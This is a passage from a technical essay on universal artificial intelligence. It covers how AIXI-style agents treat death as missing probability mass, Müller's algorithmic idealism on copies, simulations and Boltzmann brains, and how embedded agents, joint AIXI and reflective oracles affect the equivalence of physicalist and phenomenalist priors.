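
They compare this missing mass with a death state, in which the agent receives the same percept forever whatever it does. They prove that if the reward in that state is 0, every plan has the same value under both descriptions. One of the specialists had made the same point informally, seeing no real distinction between receiving no more observations and receiving "black" or "nothing" forever with a fixed reward. But the equivalence holds only when that reward is 0, so representing death as missing mass implicitly gives it a value of 0.

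Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment shows why this matters. Action 1 safely gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but half the time ends the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is multiplied by 2^(−t). Always choosing action 1 gives a total of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1. Always choosing action 2 gives an expected total of 2·(1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ...) = 2/3, because the chance of still being alive also halves at each step.

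Now subtract 3 from both rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this would make no difference to the agent's choices.

| Rewards for actions 1 and 2 | Value of each step after death | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| −2 and −1 | 0 | −2 | −1/3 |
| −2 and −1 | −3 | −2 | −7/3 |

In the second row, the perilous action becomes the better choice because death still counts as 0 and living is worth less than 0. Subtracting 3 from the value of death as well restores the original preference. The agent gives death the same probability in all three rows, so the change in behaviour comes entirely from the rewards.

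Martin and colleagues prove a general version for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some action has positive value, the agent avoids actions that lead to certain, immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. They suggest that designers could use this as a safety mechanism, because an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it could. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would create other dangers.

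### What survival teaches AIXI

AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is. Martin and colleagues show that its estimated probability of death approaches zero in a safe, computable environment, as it should, but also in a dangerous one.

Any dangerous environment has a safe counterpart, which is constructed by rescaling the probabilities of the percepts so that they sum to one at every step. The counterpart gives the same probabilities for what a surviving agent will see, but it has no risk of death. Each time AIXI survives a risk, the odds it assigns to the dangerous environment over the safe one fall. If the risk is 10 per cent at each step, those odds are multiplied by 0.9 each time, so after 50 steps even odds become about 194 to 1 in favour of the safe environment. Only AIXI's death would be evidence for the dangerous environment over the safe one, and AIXI can't learn from its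 own death.

AIXI uses Bayes' rule correctly here. Surviving 50 dangerous steps would be surprising, and a safe environment would explain it. But AIXI gets this evidence only in histories where it survives. Where the risk stays at 10 per cent, the chance of surviving forever is zero, so the steady shift in AIXI's odds matters more than their eventual limit.

AIXI can still believe that it would die if it acted differently. Suppose jumping off a cliff is certainly fatal and staying away is perfectly safe. AIXI stays away, so it never gets the evidence that surviving a jump would provide, and the odds it gives the dangerous environment against the safe counterpart never change. Martin and colleagues conclude that AIXI learns it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal in the sense that no action would kill it.

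### Missing mass as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument that missing mass tends to coincide with a real chance of death. The Solomonoff prior has missing mass because no algorithm can identify in general which programs will stop printing, so the prior has to include them all. A program may stop because it is a poor predictor rather than because the agent is about to die.

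They therefore propose treating missing mass as total ignorance about what comes next. In the earlier example, the probability of a 0 is then anywhere from 0.6 to 0.7, and that of a 1 from 0.3 to 0.4, since the missing 0.1 could go to either or be split between them. The reasoner holds a credal set, which contains every probability distribution that results from allocating the missing mass.

Wyeth and Hutter study a pessimistic rule for how an agent with a credal set chooses between plans. The rule, the Choquet integral, values each plan by its expected utility under the worst distribution in the set. In the perilous environment, the worst possible continuation gives the smallest possible reward, 1, at every step. Always choosing action 2 is then worth 4/3, whereas always choosing action 1 is still worth 1. An agent that interprets the missing mass as ignorance will therefore take the perilous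 action, unlike one that interprets it as death.

The difference disappears if the lowest possible reward is 0. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the pessimistic value then equals the standard one, because the worst continuation is an endless run of 0s. The two agents will make the same choices, although only one thinks it might die. Wyeth and Hutter find that the pessimistic values are in some respects easier to approximate by computer, but they admit that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism.

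A physicalist can distinguish the two sources of missing mass. If 10 per cent is missing, seven points might come from worlds where the anvil destroys the agent and three from programs that get stuck in their calculations. The induced prior contains only the total, so a phenomenalist who copies it cannot tell how much of the missing mass represents death.

### The lever

How an agent treats its own death can also change what it predicts it will see if it survives. Suppose a lever is equally likely to be deadly or safe. A deadly lever kills nine in ten of those who pull it and shows the survivors a red light. A safe lever harms nobody and shows a green light. An agent pulls the lever and finds itself alive but has not yet looked at the light.

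| Treatment of death | Deadly lever, agent dies | Deadly lever, red | Safe lever, green | Probability of red for a survivor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths count as lost probability | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1/11 |
| Normalize each hypothesis so that inputs always continue | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/2 |

In the first row, survival is evidence that the lever is safe. The second row removes this evidence because the agent is certain to survive under both hypotheses. Normalizing the whole prior after combining the hypotheses would not have this effect, because it would rescale 0.05 and 0.5 to sum to one and red would still get 1/11.

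The right answer is 1/11 for an agent that was at risk of dying. If 2,000 agents pull levers and half the levers are deadly, about 1,100 survive and 100 of those see red. The answer would be 1/2 if something guaranteed the agent's survival whichever lever it had. For example, an experimenter might replace each agent that dies and repeat the trial until one lives, then let only that survivor look at the light.

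Counting rules give the same two numbers if ten copies of the agent pull the lever and a deadly lever kills exactly nine. Self-indication gives 1/11, because a safe lever leaves ten times as many survivors as a deadly one. Self-sampling gives 1/2 if its reference class contains only survivors.

Either form of prior can produce either forecast. A physicalist could keep each world's weight unchanged as long as someone in it survives, and a phenomenalist who keeps the missing mass will assign red 1/11. A reasoner who allows only hypotheses on which inputs continue, however, could assign red 1/11 from the start but could not justify that number by the risk of death.

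The two forms of prior can still disagree if the agent keeps pulling the same lever. The Solomonoff prior includes both the deadly hypothesis and a normalized version of it, in which the light is always red and nobody dies. Suppose normalizing takes five bits, so that the normalized version starts with 1/32 of the deadly hypothesis's weight. The agent is still about 76 per cent sure that the lever is deadly after one red light, but only about 3 per cent sure after three.

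If the agent has watched the lever kill others, the hypothesis that the lever is harmless to it needs an exception for this one agent. A physicalist with a fixed locating map has to put that exception into the physics, as with the towel over the camera. If the exception takes 100 bits to describe, the agent needs to survive about 30 times to reach even odds. With open-ended maps, the exception again takes as few bits as it does for the phenomenalist.

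### Testing a forecast of death

After three red lights, the phenomenalist puts the chance that a fourth pull will kill it at about 3 per cent, while the physicalist with the fixed map puts the chance at 90 per cent. Both are certain that any light they see will be red. They disagree only about whether they will see a light at all, and neither will observe the outcome if it dies.

Other people can observe the agent's death, and by that standard a forecast of it is an ordinary prediction. If 1,000 agents in this position pull deadly levers, about 900 will die. When death is scored like any other outcome, the 90 per cent forecast has an average log loss of about 0.47 bits per agent, and the 3 per cent forecast about 4.65.

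The agents' own records give the opposite result. Each survivor who forecast a 90 per cent chance of death has lost 3.3 bits, while each one who forecast 3 per cent has lost only 0.04. The bounds on log loss that follow from dominance have the same bias, because they count only the observations an agent receives. An agent can therefore gather evidence against its forecast of death but never see it come true, so by its own record it always does at least as well if it never expected to die.

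Whether the outside record counts depends partly on the prior. Under a physicalist prior, a single set of worlds determines both the chance that the agent's observations end and the chance that someone else finds the wreckage, so the two forecasts have to be consistent. A phenomenalist prior covers only one observer's sequence of observations. The agent's prior has no probabilities for what others see after the agent's sequence ends. In an onlooker's prior, the wreckage is one more observation, but nothing in the phenomenalist form itself connects that prior to the agent's.

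One can argue instead that a forecast of death is really an attitude to risk. In the perilous environment, an agent that is certain that it will survive might care half as much about everything that follows each choice of action 2. It would then value every plan exactly as an agent that expects a 50 per cent chance of death does, so nobody could tell from their choices which one expected to die. The same difficulty arises in the zero-reward case, where belief in death and pessimism under ignorance lead to the same actions.

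This argument works when the agent already knows its environment, or when every hypothesis gives the same chance of death. Survival then multiplies all the weights by the same factor, so the forecasts of observations don't change. If the hypotheses give different chances of death, updating on survival changes their relative weights, and the agent's next observation can show whether it was right to update. The lever is dangerous under only one hypothesis, so the forecast of red depends on whether the agent updates on survival. If the lever killed nine in ten under both hypotheses, a survivor would give red a probability of 1/2 either way, and the danger would matter only to the decision whether to pull.

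## Could a theory that starts from observations contradict physics about what comes next?

So far the Solomonoff prior has been a set of starting beliefs, which can lead a reasoner to make bad forecasts. The physicist Markus Müller instead treats its probabilities as a law of nature that gives the real chances of what an observer will see next. His theory agrees with physics wherever observers build up long records. Its predictions can differ for copies, simulations and observers with short histories, although in some of these cases physics makes no prediction without an extra assumption.

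### Müller's postulates

Müller published the theory in *Quantum* in 2020 as *Law without law* and renamed it in *Algorithmic idealism* (Müller, 2024). He takes quantum theory as his model. In his slides for a 2026 talk, also titled *Algorithmic idealism*, he points out that quantum theory gives the probability of seeing a spot in some region of a screen but assigns no probability to the particle having gone through the left slit. Müller wants a theory that answers "what will I see?" in every case, including those where nobody else can check the answer.

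The updated *Algorithmic Idealism* (Müller, 2026) states two postulates. The first is that there is a set of "self states", the patterns that one can be at a given moment, and that an agent's self state determines everything there is to say about the agent, including its past and future. The second is that an agent moves at random from one self state to another, and a universal method of induction gives the objective likelihood of each move. A person's self state might be the pattern of connections in their brain, but any pattern counts, conscious or not. Müller also applies the postulates to a hard disk and to the whole Earth.

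The only version with proofs so far is the "bit model". Its self states are finite strings of bits, each step adds one bit, and the chance that the next bit is b is

P_1st(b|x) = M(xb) / [M(x0) + M(x1)],

where M is the Solomonoff prior. Since a state only ever grows, it contains the observer's whole observation sequence. The formula rescales away the missing mass, so in this model every observer has a next observation.

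### How a world appears

Nothing in the postulates mentions a world. Müller derives the appearance of one from a theorem he calls inverse Solomonoff induction. Suppose that M really does govern the bits an observer receives, and let μ be any computable probability distribution over sequences. Then, with M-probability at least 2^(−K(μ)),

M(b|x₁...xₙ) − μ(b|x₁...xₙ) → 0 as n → ∞, for b = 0 and b = 1.

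This holds because M dominates μ. M is a weighted sum that includes μ with a weight of about 2^(−K(μ)), so drawing a sequence from M is like drawing a process at random and then letting it produce the bits. If the process drawn is μ, the ordinary convergence theorem applies and M's forecasts approach μ's.

From then on the observer can act as if a computation that follows μ were producing its observations. That computation serves as an external world. It starts in a simple state, runs by simple probabilistic laws and contains much besides the observer. Müller notes that a short description of μ has to cover both the world and the observer's place in it, so it corresponds to Hutter's pair (q, s). He calls such worlds convenient fictions and doesn't think any machine runs the computation.

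Müller argues that a prior that favours simplicity is compatible with observations as complicated as ours, because only the process that generates them has to be simple. For example, a fair coin has a very short description, even though a million tosses of it do not.

The theorem gives only weak support for a world like ours. An endless run of 1s takes a few bits to describe, while Hutter estimated that known physics takes 16,000 bits even after compression, so the theorem guarantees our world a chance of only 2^(−16,000). It does support giving more weight to the process with the shorter description when two processes fit a detailed self state equally well. This is the usual preference for simple theories, except that Müller derives it from a law about observers.

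### First-person and third-person chances

Müller's example of a shared world has two guinea pigs, Abby and Bambi. Abby seems to live in a simple computable world. One locating map takes that world's state to Abby's own history, and another takes it to the history recorded in Bambi's brain. The laws of Abby's world determine P_3rd(b|x), the chance that Bambi's brain, having recorded x, will record b next. Bambi's own next experience depends on P_1st(b|x), which comes from M and doesn't refer to Abby's world.

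The two chances could differ. *Law without law* proves that they converge under certain conditions. If P_3rd is computable, then with P_3rd-probability one

P_1st(b|x₁...xₙ) − P_3rd(b|x₁...xₙ) → 0 as n → ∞.

If Bambi has a long enough history and her record never loses bits, she will see what Abby expects her to see. In slides for an earlier talk, *From observers to physics via algorithmic information theory*, Müller says that Bambi must be "old" enough. To explain why the bare record is enough, he imagines giving scientists with vast computing power a complete description of the Earth at one moment. From the fossils, photographs and films, they could work out the laws of physics and much of the Earth's surroundings, and so forecast the Earth's next state. A universal method of induction could do the same with any self state that contains enough data.

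This is the earlier convergence theorem with P_3rd as the true source, and the earlier bound on total error applies too. If Bambi's world and her place in it take about 16,100 bits to describe, the squared differences between the two theories' chances for each bit add up to at most about 11,200, give or take a constant. On average, the chances will then differ by more than 0.1 on fewer than about 1.1 million bits, which is very few for a brain that takes in millions of bits a second. But 16,100 is probably too low, because it leaves out the bridge.

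Even after a long record of observations, the theory's predictions only approximately match those of physics. Suppose an observer has seen n 1s in a row and physics guarantees another. Müller puts the chance of a 0 at 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. For most n this is roughly 1/n, so after about a million 1s it is typically around one in a million. Müller accepts that large fluctuations in the laws of nature would count against his theory if it predicted them, since we observe none.

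Müller's theory uses the same mathematics as a phenomenalist prior, but it treats M as the law of what observers see. Suppose Bambi's record is still short, and that physics gives y a chance of 0.8 while M gives it 0.025. If M is only a prior, 0.025 is a bad forecast that more data would improve. In Müller's theory, 0.025 is the correct chance that Bambi sees y, and 0.8 is only the chance that her brain records it. If Abby repeated the experiment with 1,000 guinea pigs, she would find y recorded in about 800 brains, as Müller's theory also predicts.

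### Zombies and changelings

The first-person and third-person chances generally differ when the self state is much simpler than the process that would continue it (K(x) ≪ K(P_3rd)). For example, a device that has recorded 50 bits can't contain enough information to identify a world that takes 16,000 bits to describe. Müller's earlier slides describe an observer in this position as diverting into a parallel world of her own. What stays behind, which he called a probabilistic zombie, looks and behaves like an observer, but nobody has its first-person perspective.

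*Algorithmic Idealism* changes the name to "probabilistic changeling", after the substitute child of European folklore, because "zombie" wrongly suggests something unconscious. Müller gives the example of Charlie, who lives in a simulated world on a desktop computer. Her self state contains enough information for universal induction to infer the laws of her world. The computer's owner then places a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit beside her house. This changes the third-person chances, because the simulated Charlie will now react with surprise. The first-person chances stay the same, because they depend only on her self state, which the owner did not alter. According to Müller, Charlie will therefore probably go on living in a world without the rabbit. The figure on the screen now represents a changeling who sees the rabbit, is as conscious as Charlie was and remembers Charlie's life as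 her own.

A physicalist who knows about the rabbit and that this is the only run of the simulation would say that Charlie is certain to see it. If three other runs continued unaltered, a rule that counts all matching observers equally would give Charlie a 1/4 probability of seeing the rabbit.

Charlie could make the same forecast whichever view is right. She has never seen a sign of outside interference, so as a physicalist she would also consider a rabbit extremely unlikely. If the owner had convincingly warned her, the warning would have become part of her self state, and universal induction might then predict the rabbit too. The two views disagree about whether her forecast comes true. A physicalist would say that she made a reasonable forecast and was wrong, while Müller would say that she was probably right and that somebody else sees the rabbit.

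Müller argues that what a person experiences next can be correctly explained both by their brain, as most people would say, and by a law about strings. Similarly, the Great Wall exists because people in ancient China wanted protection from nomads, and also because of the initial state of the universe and the laws of physics. Both explanations can be correct as long as they lead to the same result. They lead to different results for a changeling, and Müller accepts that the brain explains experience only under conditions that hold throughout ordinary life.

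### Boltzmann brains and simulations

Müller claims that you should never bet on being a Boltzmann brain, however many there are. Suppose the universe contains one ordinary brain in your self state and 10^100 Boltzmann brains in the same state. Physics predicts an ordinary evening for the ordinary brain and chaos or disintegration for the others. P_1st cannot agree with both forecasts. Müller argues that it agrees with the forecast for the ordinary brain, because induction extends the regularities in your memories and the number of brains doesn't enter the calculation. P_1st therefore contradicts physics about what happens next to the Boltzmann brains, which makes them changelings.

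A physicalist who gives all the matching brains equal weight will expect chaos and give an ordinary evening only about one chance in 10^100. A physicalist who penalises long locating maps will probably agree with Müller. As with the presumptuous philosopher, the bits needed to pick out one brain cancel the advantage in numbers, and more bits are needed to distinguish that brain from all the fluctuations that didn't produce it. Srednicki and Hartle can reach the same forecast by excluding Boltzmann brains from their distribution. The disagreement about the evening therefore comes from using different counting rules.

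Müller's remaining distinctive view is that the question "am I a Boltzmann brain?" has no answer, because you are the self state, which occurs in all the brains. A physicalist thinks the question has an answer that we may not know.

Müller takes the same view of the argument that we are probably simulated because simulated minds will outnumber biological ones. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 observers in your exact self state are in simulations, and in a tenth of those simulations the Moon is about to turn into the laughing face of the simulation's creator. If you count every observer equally, the probability that you will see this happen is about 10 per cent. Müller expects the Moon to stay as it is, whatever the numbers. He sees no difference between living in a world and living in a perfect, isolated simulation of it, so he does not conclude that you are unsimulated.

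Müller argues that shutting down an isolated simulation leaves its inhabitants almost unaffected. Charlie's self state still has the same best explanation, so the probabilities of what she observes next barely change. They shift very slightly because one way of producing her observations, a larger world with a computer in it, has disappeared. Müller compares such a simulation to a film, whose characters are not harmed if someone destroys the reel. The comparison fails for a simulation that receives information from outside, since the best explanation of its inhabitants' states may then include the computer.

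| Case | Physicalist who counts matching observers equally | Müller |
|---|---|---|
| 10^100 Boltzmann brains and one ordinary brain | Chaos, almost certainly | An ordinary evening, almost certainly |
| Owner adds a rabbit to the only run | Charlie sees the rabbit | Charlie probably sees no rabbit |
| Owner adds a rabbit to one run of four | Probability of a rabbit 1/4 | Charlie probably sees no rabbit |
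| Owner shuts down the only run | No next observation | Charlie's life goes on |
| Owner shuts down one run of ten | Probability 1/10 of no next observation, or 0 if the rule counts only survivors | Charlie's life goes on |

The last row shows that a physicalist can also conclude that Charlie is safe, if the universe is large enough to contain other copies of her and the physicalist counts only the copies that survive. Under that rule, she always has a next observation. Müller's theory reaches the same conclusion without assuming other copies.

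### The patient and the doctor

Müller opens his 2024 paper with a story set in 2048. A dying patient has paid a company called AfterMath to scan their body after death, which will destroy it, and then run them as a simulation. The patient asks, "Will I really wake up in the computer simulation?" The doctor, a former physicist, laughs and calls this a non-question. In the doctor's view, the patient already knows that there is a human being now and that there will be a computer running a simulation later, so there is nothing left to be uncertain about.

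Experiments on other people would not show whether patients really wake in the simulation. AfterMath could scan thousands of patients and ask each simulated person whether they had just woken from their deathbed. All of them would say yes, whether the patients had really woken or had died and left behind replicas with their memories. Müller admits that someone could invent a law under which patients wake only if the hospital room was below 30 °C during the scan. The room's temperature would then show which patients had woken, but only to someone who already accepted that law.

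Restriction A is Caroline Jones and Müller's name for this gap, where physical theories do not, or cannot, supply joint probabilities for what all the agents in a situation will observe. With a single agent, physical theory gives that agent no forecast of its own next observation. In an example from the 2026 slides, Freya wakes as two copies, one in a blue room and one in a green room. Classical physics describes both rooms completely but gives no probability that Freya will see blue.

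Srednicki and Hartle fill the same gap with their xerographic distribution. Müller agrees that any such rule, including equal weights for all copies, is a separate addition to physics. He doubts that equal weights are the right rule, and considers a case in which someone makes infinitely many copies of Freya, each slightly less like her than the one before. Equal weights are impossible in that case, and there is no clear point at which the copies stop counting as Freya.

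Müller uses a distinction from Adlam's *Against Self-Location* to separate this problem from ordinary uncertainty about where one is. A belief is superficially self-locating if facts about the world can settle it. For example, a patient who wonders "where am I?" can instead ask where the patient with a certain name and ID number is, and look up the answer in the hospital's records. A purely self-locating belief, the only kind Restriction A affects, remains open even when all such facts are known. An agent might know that it is one of three identical copies and what is outside each door, but not which door is its own. If it found a room number on the wall, the question would become superficially self-locating.

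The patient's question is harder than the copies' question because it also concerns what counts as the patient's future. A physicalist can adopt a locating map that follows memories, and under that map the patient is certain to wake in the simulation if AfterMath keeps its promise. A map that follows the body ends at the scanner, so it gives no next observation. If AfterMath runs nine copies in a garden and one in an office, the map that follows memories also needs a counting rule. Weighting the copies equally gives a 0.9 probability of waking in the garden.

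In Müller's theory, the probability of a new state depends on how much information it takes to describe that state given the old one, not on how many times the simulation is run. The patient's memory of signing the contract already supplies part of the description. If waking in a plain room takes 40 further bits and waking in a custom-made paradise takes 1,000, the plain room is favoured by a factor of about 2^960. Müller therefore warns that a complicated paradise will probably not work. He also suspects that the patient has wasted their money, because the simulated world exists as a mathematical structure whether or not anyone runs it, and he advises them to "be hopeful".

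Restriction A takes a different form when there are several agents. Müller relies on a theorem that Bong and colleagues published in 2020. Two people in sealed laboratories each measure one particle of an entangled pair. An experimenter outside each laboratory either asks the person inside for the result or performs a quantum measurement on the whole laboratory, including the person. If quantum theory applies to people in laboratories, the experimenters' results can follow a pattern that no joint probability distribution over all four people's results can reproduce, unless some influences travel faster than light or the experimenters don't choose their measurements freely. The accompanying experiment used the path of a photon in place of each person inside, so the pattern has not yet appeared with anything most people would call an observer.

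Müller regards the theorem as evidence that observers do not always share one world, while granting that other interpretations are possible. The theorem is a problem for a physicalist whose worlds assign one definite result to every observer. But the equivalence between the two forms of prior applies to one observer at a time, and each person in the experiment could still have a forecast of their own result.

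### Can anyone check the first-person chances?

Müller argues that if his theory succeeds in cases everyone can check, we should trust it more in cases they can't. But the convergence theorem implies that in the checkable cases its forecasts nearly match those of physics, so success there cannot favour it over physics combined with some other rule for copies. The theory would gain more support if it predicted something that is only an assumption in physics. Müller counts the existence of simple laws as one such prediction. He hopes to add some features of quantum theory, but has only preliminary results for these.

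An agent could also test the theory privately by entering the simulation. Suppose someone wakes in an elaborate paradise and concludes that Müller was wrong, since his theory made this very unlikely. But a changeling with exactly those memories would exist even if Müller was right. Bostrom answered the same difficulty in cosmology by taking the evidence to be what *we* observe, which would make the paradise count against Müller. That answer, however, assumes that the evidence bears on first-person chances, and the doctor denies that there are any.

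The probabilities also depend on the choice of universal machine. Let x be the patient's entire history and y the first minute in the simulation. We can alter any universal machine so that it prints x followed by y unless its input begins with seven 1s. If the input does, the machine ignores those 1s and works as before. The altered machine can still run every program, but it gives y a probability of more than 0.99 after x. A similar alteration would favour any other continuation. Müller counts a result as a prediction of the bit model only if it holds for every universal machine. His limit theorems pass this test, but no particular probability of waking does. The advice about Boltzmann brains also fails it on any single occasion, unless we exclude machines with such special instructions.

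The forecasts also depend on the choice of self state. Müller applies his postulates to a person's brain, the left half of that brain and the whole Earth, treating each as a pattern. With enough data, the probabilities for each approach those of physics, but in the unusual cases they depend on how much detail the self state includes. An ordinary brain and a Boltzmann brain share a self state only if the description omits whatever differs between them.

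Müller calls the bit model preliminary, mainly because its self states never lose information, whereas people forget things. He has not yet proved his theorems for a model with forgetting, so he makes no definite claim about death. In one model he considers, an observer that loses nearly all memory "falls out" of one world and later finds itself in another.

The doctor's objection would remain even if Müller solved all these problems. Müller finds it absurd that nothing could be said about what a copied agent should expect, because the agent will see something and something must determine what. A physicalist can answer that physics already determines what is seen. One Freya will see blue and another will see green, and no third outcome is left to explain. Müller compares the doctor's position to the view that "are viruses alive?" has no definite answer. He rejects the doctor's position partly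 because people will need guidance if copying technology arrives.

In Müller's theory, agents are not fundamental and there is no fact about which of several identical brains you are, so he has already given up some of what would make the question of what comes next definite. Yet the theory still needs a fact about which self state you will be in next. His second postulate supplies the rule for connecting moments that Wei Dai found missing from UDASSA, but only someone who already thinks the moments belong to one continuing observer will see a need for it.

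## Does the equivalence hold for an agent that acts on the world it is part of?

An agent chooses between actions by comparing their consequences, so it needs forecasts for actions it will never take, and it cannot check those forecasts against what it observes. Two priors can therefore give the same predictions for everything an agent will see and still imply that different actions are best. The equivalence holds for agents that act only if the priors give the same predictions for every possible series of actions.

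### The fork

Suppose a robot comes to the same fork every morning. The left path leads to a field, where it earns a reward of 1 for the day. The robot has two models of the right path. In the mine model, the path leads to a mine where the robot would earn 3 a day from then on. In the pit model, it leads to a pit where the robot would be trapped forever and earn nothing. Both models predict that the robot always goes left, and so far it has.

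Both models give the robot's record a probability of 1, so after 1,000 mornings the odds between them are the same as at the start. The models have the same induced prior over everything the robot does and sees, but their predictions about the path on the right differ. The usual formula for a forecast, P(xy)/P(x), cannot express this difference because both models give a right turn a probability of zero, so the formula divides zero by zero.

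Hutter's AIXI avoids this problem by treating actions as inputs from outside. Each of its hypotheses is a table that gives the probability of every series of percepts for every series of actions. A phenomenalist can copy a physicalist's whole table, including the entries for going right, without mentioning mines or pits. If the two also have the same rewards and the same rule for choosing, they will always act alike.

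Two agents with similar but not identical tables can fare very differently. Going right is worth 3*p* a day on average, where *p* is the robot's probability for the mine model, so the robot goes right only if *p* is above 1/3.

| Probability of the mine model | Daily value of left | Daily value of right | Choice | Daily reward missed if the mine is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | Right | 0 |
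| 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | Left, every morning | 2 |

The two robots' probabilities differ by a factor of at most 2. If they were only forecasting, their total log losses would differ by at most one bit. The second robot's forecasts along its own path are perfect, since it predicts the field every morning and finds it. But if the mine is real, the reward it misses grows without limit.

No general theorem protects agents from a bad choice of prior. In forecasting, changing the universal machine alters the error bounds only by a constant. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) point out that no comparable result is known for AIXI, and they describe unlucky or adversarial choices of machine that make it misbehave drastically. They also prove that every policy is Pareto optimal across all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well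 in all of them and better in at least one. Pareto optimality therefore cannot rule out a bad prior.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) explain how the error can persist in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*. Like AIXI at the cliff, a Bayesian agent that avoids an action it considers dangerous never gets the evidence that would correct its prior. They show that Thompson sampling explores enough to overcome this. At the fork, a Thompson sampler that gave the mine model a probability of 0.25 would act on that model about one morning in four, so it would soon turn right. If it then fell into the pit, it would still count as having learned to act optimally, because no action available in the pit would bring more reward.

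### Actions as part of the sequence

A physicalist can object to AIXI's table because the robot is part of the world, so the laws that govern the mine also govern which way the robot turns. The simplest phenomenalist counterpart puts actions and percepts into one string and applies the Solomonoff prior M to the whole string. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study such an agent, which they call joint AIXI. After a history h and an action a, it gives the percept e a probability of M(hae)/M(ha).

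Joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence about its environment. Suppose designers who knew of a mine tended to build robots that favour the right path. The robot goes right with probability 0.8 under the mine model and 0.2 under the pit model, and the two models start out equally likely. If the robot goes right, joint AIXI raises the probability of the mine model to 0.8, while ordinary AIXI leaves it at 0.5. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a kind of evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good it would be to learn that one had taken them.

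Actions and percepts now form one sequence, so the earlier dominance results apply directly. But they limit the total loss on actions and percepts together, and an agent needs accurate forecasts of the percepts in particular. For example, suppose an environment has two actions, 0 and 1, no observations, and a reward equal to the action. One hypothesis treats the actions as coin tosses and correctly predicts that the reward copies them. It loses one bit per round, all of it on the actions. If this hypothesis takes *c* bits to specify, joint AIXI's total loss over 1,000 rounds is at most 1,000 + *c* bits. If joint AIXI loses only 200 bits on the actions, it could still lose 800 + *c* bits on the rewards without exceeding the bound, even though the rewards are trivial to predict.

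Wyeth and Hutter use a theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane to prove that joint AIXI can fail in this environment. For some infinite sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the correct reward is infinitely often below 1 by at least a fixed amount. Its probability for the whole sequence of correct rewards therefore shrinks to zero. Ordinary AIXI gives the copying environment a fixed positive weight, so its probability for the same sequence never falls below that weight. Joint AIXI's forecasts therefore do not dominate ordinary AIXI's.

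The proof depends on an adversary choosing the actions. The series has to be uncomputable, and Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that the construction of the series uses the prior's own forecasts to pick the free bits. Joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce such a series. Wyeth and Hutter therefore do not know whether joint AIXI would learn to behave well in reasonable environments.

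Wyeth and Hutter show that if the forecasts are rescaled to remove the missing mass, joint AIXI learns to predict any deterministic environment that a program can approximate from below, whatever the actions, provided that the interaction never ends. In the copying environment, the rescaled probability of the correct reward approaches 1, so the original probability of the wrong reward must approach 0. The recurring shortfall in the original forecasts is therefore almost entirely missing mass. An agent that interpreted missing mass as a chance of death would repeatedly come to believe that a harmless action might kill it.

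It is an open question whether the rescaled version also learns environments that involve chance. Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

### An agent outside its own hypotheses

Wyeth and Hutter consider adversarial actions because AIXI's own actions come from a process that is not among its hypotheses. The Solomonoff prior includes only processes that a program can at least approximate from below. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that AIXI is not even limit computable, meaning that no program can produce a series of guesses that converges to its choices. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, give the example of a game between two copies of AIXI, which neither copy can model accurately.

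Physicalist hypotheses don't solve this problem. An ideal physicalist who sums over all computable worlds also makes forecasts that no program can compute. If it acts on those forecasts, none of those worlds can contain it. The earlier equivalence argument assumed that the observer was a computable process inside a computable world, which isn't true of an ideal reasoner of either kind.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why adding the missing agent to the hypotheses can require further additions without end when two agents are trying to predict each other. If the second agent adds the first one's strategy to its hypotheses, its forecasts change, and its own best strategy may change too. If it does, the first agent must add that new strategy, which may change its own best strategy in turn. The solution has to be a set of hypotheses that already contains the best strategies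 for agents who hold those hypotheses.

Reflective oracles make such a set possible. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program may be unable to answer. A reflective oracle answers whether a machine T, given input x, outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. T may query the same oracle, and the oracle can avoid contradiction by answering some questions at random. Leike and colleagues describe a machine that queries the oracle about whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0, then outputs whichever the oracle says is less likely. Any fixed answer would be false, so the oracle gives each answer with equal probability, and the machine outputs 1 exactly half the time. This is consistent because the oracle may give either answer when the true probability equals p, which is one half here.

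The oracle also assigns output probabilities to machines that may run forever. Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle assigns 1 some fixed probability between 0.3 and 0.5, and gives the rest to 0. Because the two probabilities sum to 1, there is no missing probability that could stand for death, so a reflective reasoner can represent its own death only if its hypotheses include a symbol or a state for it.

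A predictor that uses a reflective oracle can combine the forecasts of all machines that use the oracle, including itself. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) notes that such a predictor could model an environment that it is part of. Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable, unlike AIXI.

The first half of the equivalence argument then works even for worlds that contain the predictor. If a physicalist's worlds and locating maps are machines with access to the oracle, and the oracle is enough to compute the forecasts of each pair of world and map, then each pair is one of the phenomenalist's hypotheses, as each pair of ordinary programs was before.

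Kusum's results imply that a reflective predictor also avoids the failure in the copying environment. The proof compares it with a rival that uses the predictor's forecasts for the actions but always predicts that the reward will copy the action. With the oracle, this rival is one of the predictor's hypotheses, so the predictor's total loss can exceed the rival's by at most a fixed number of bits. Both have the same loss on the actions, so the same limit applies to the difference in their losses on the rewards. The ordinary Solomonoff prior lacks this guarantee, because a rival built from its forecasts need not be among its hypotheses.

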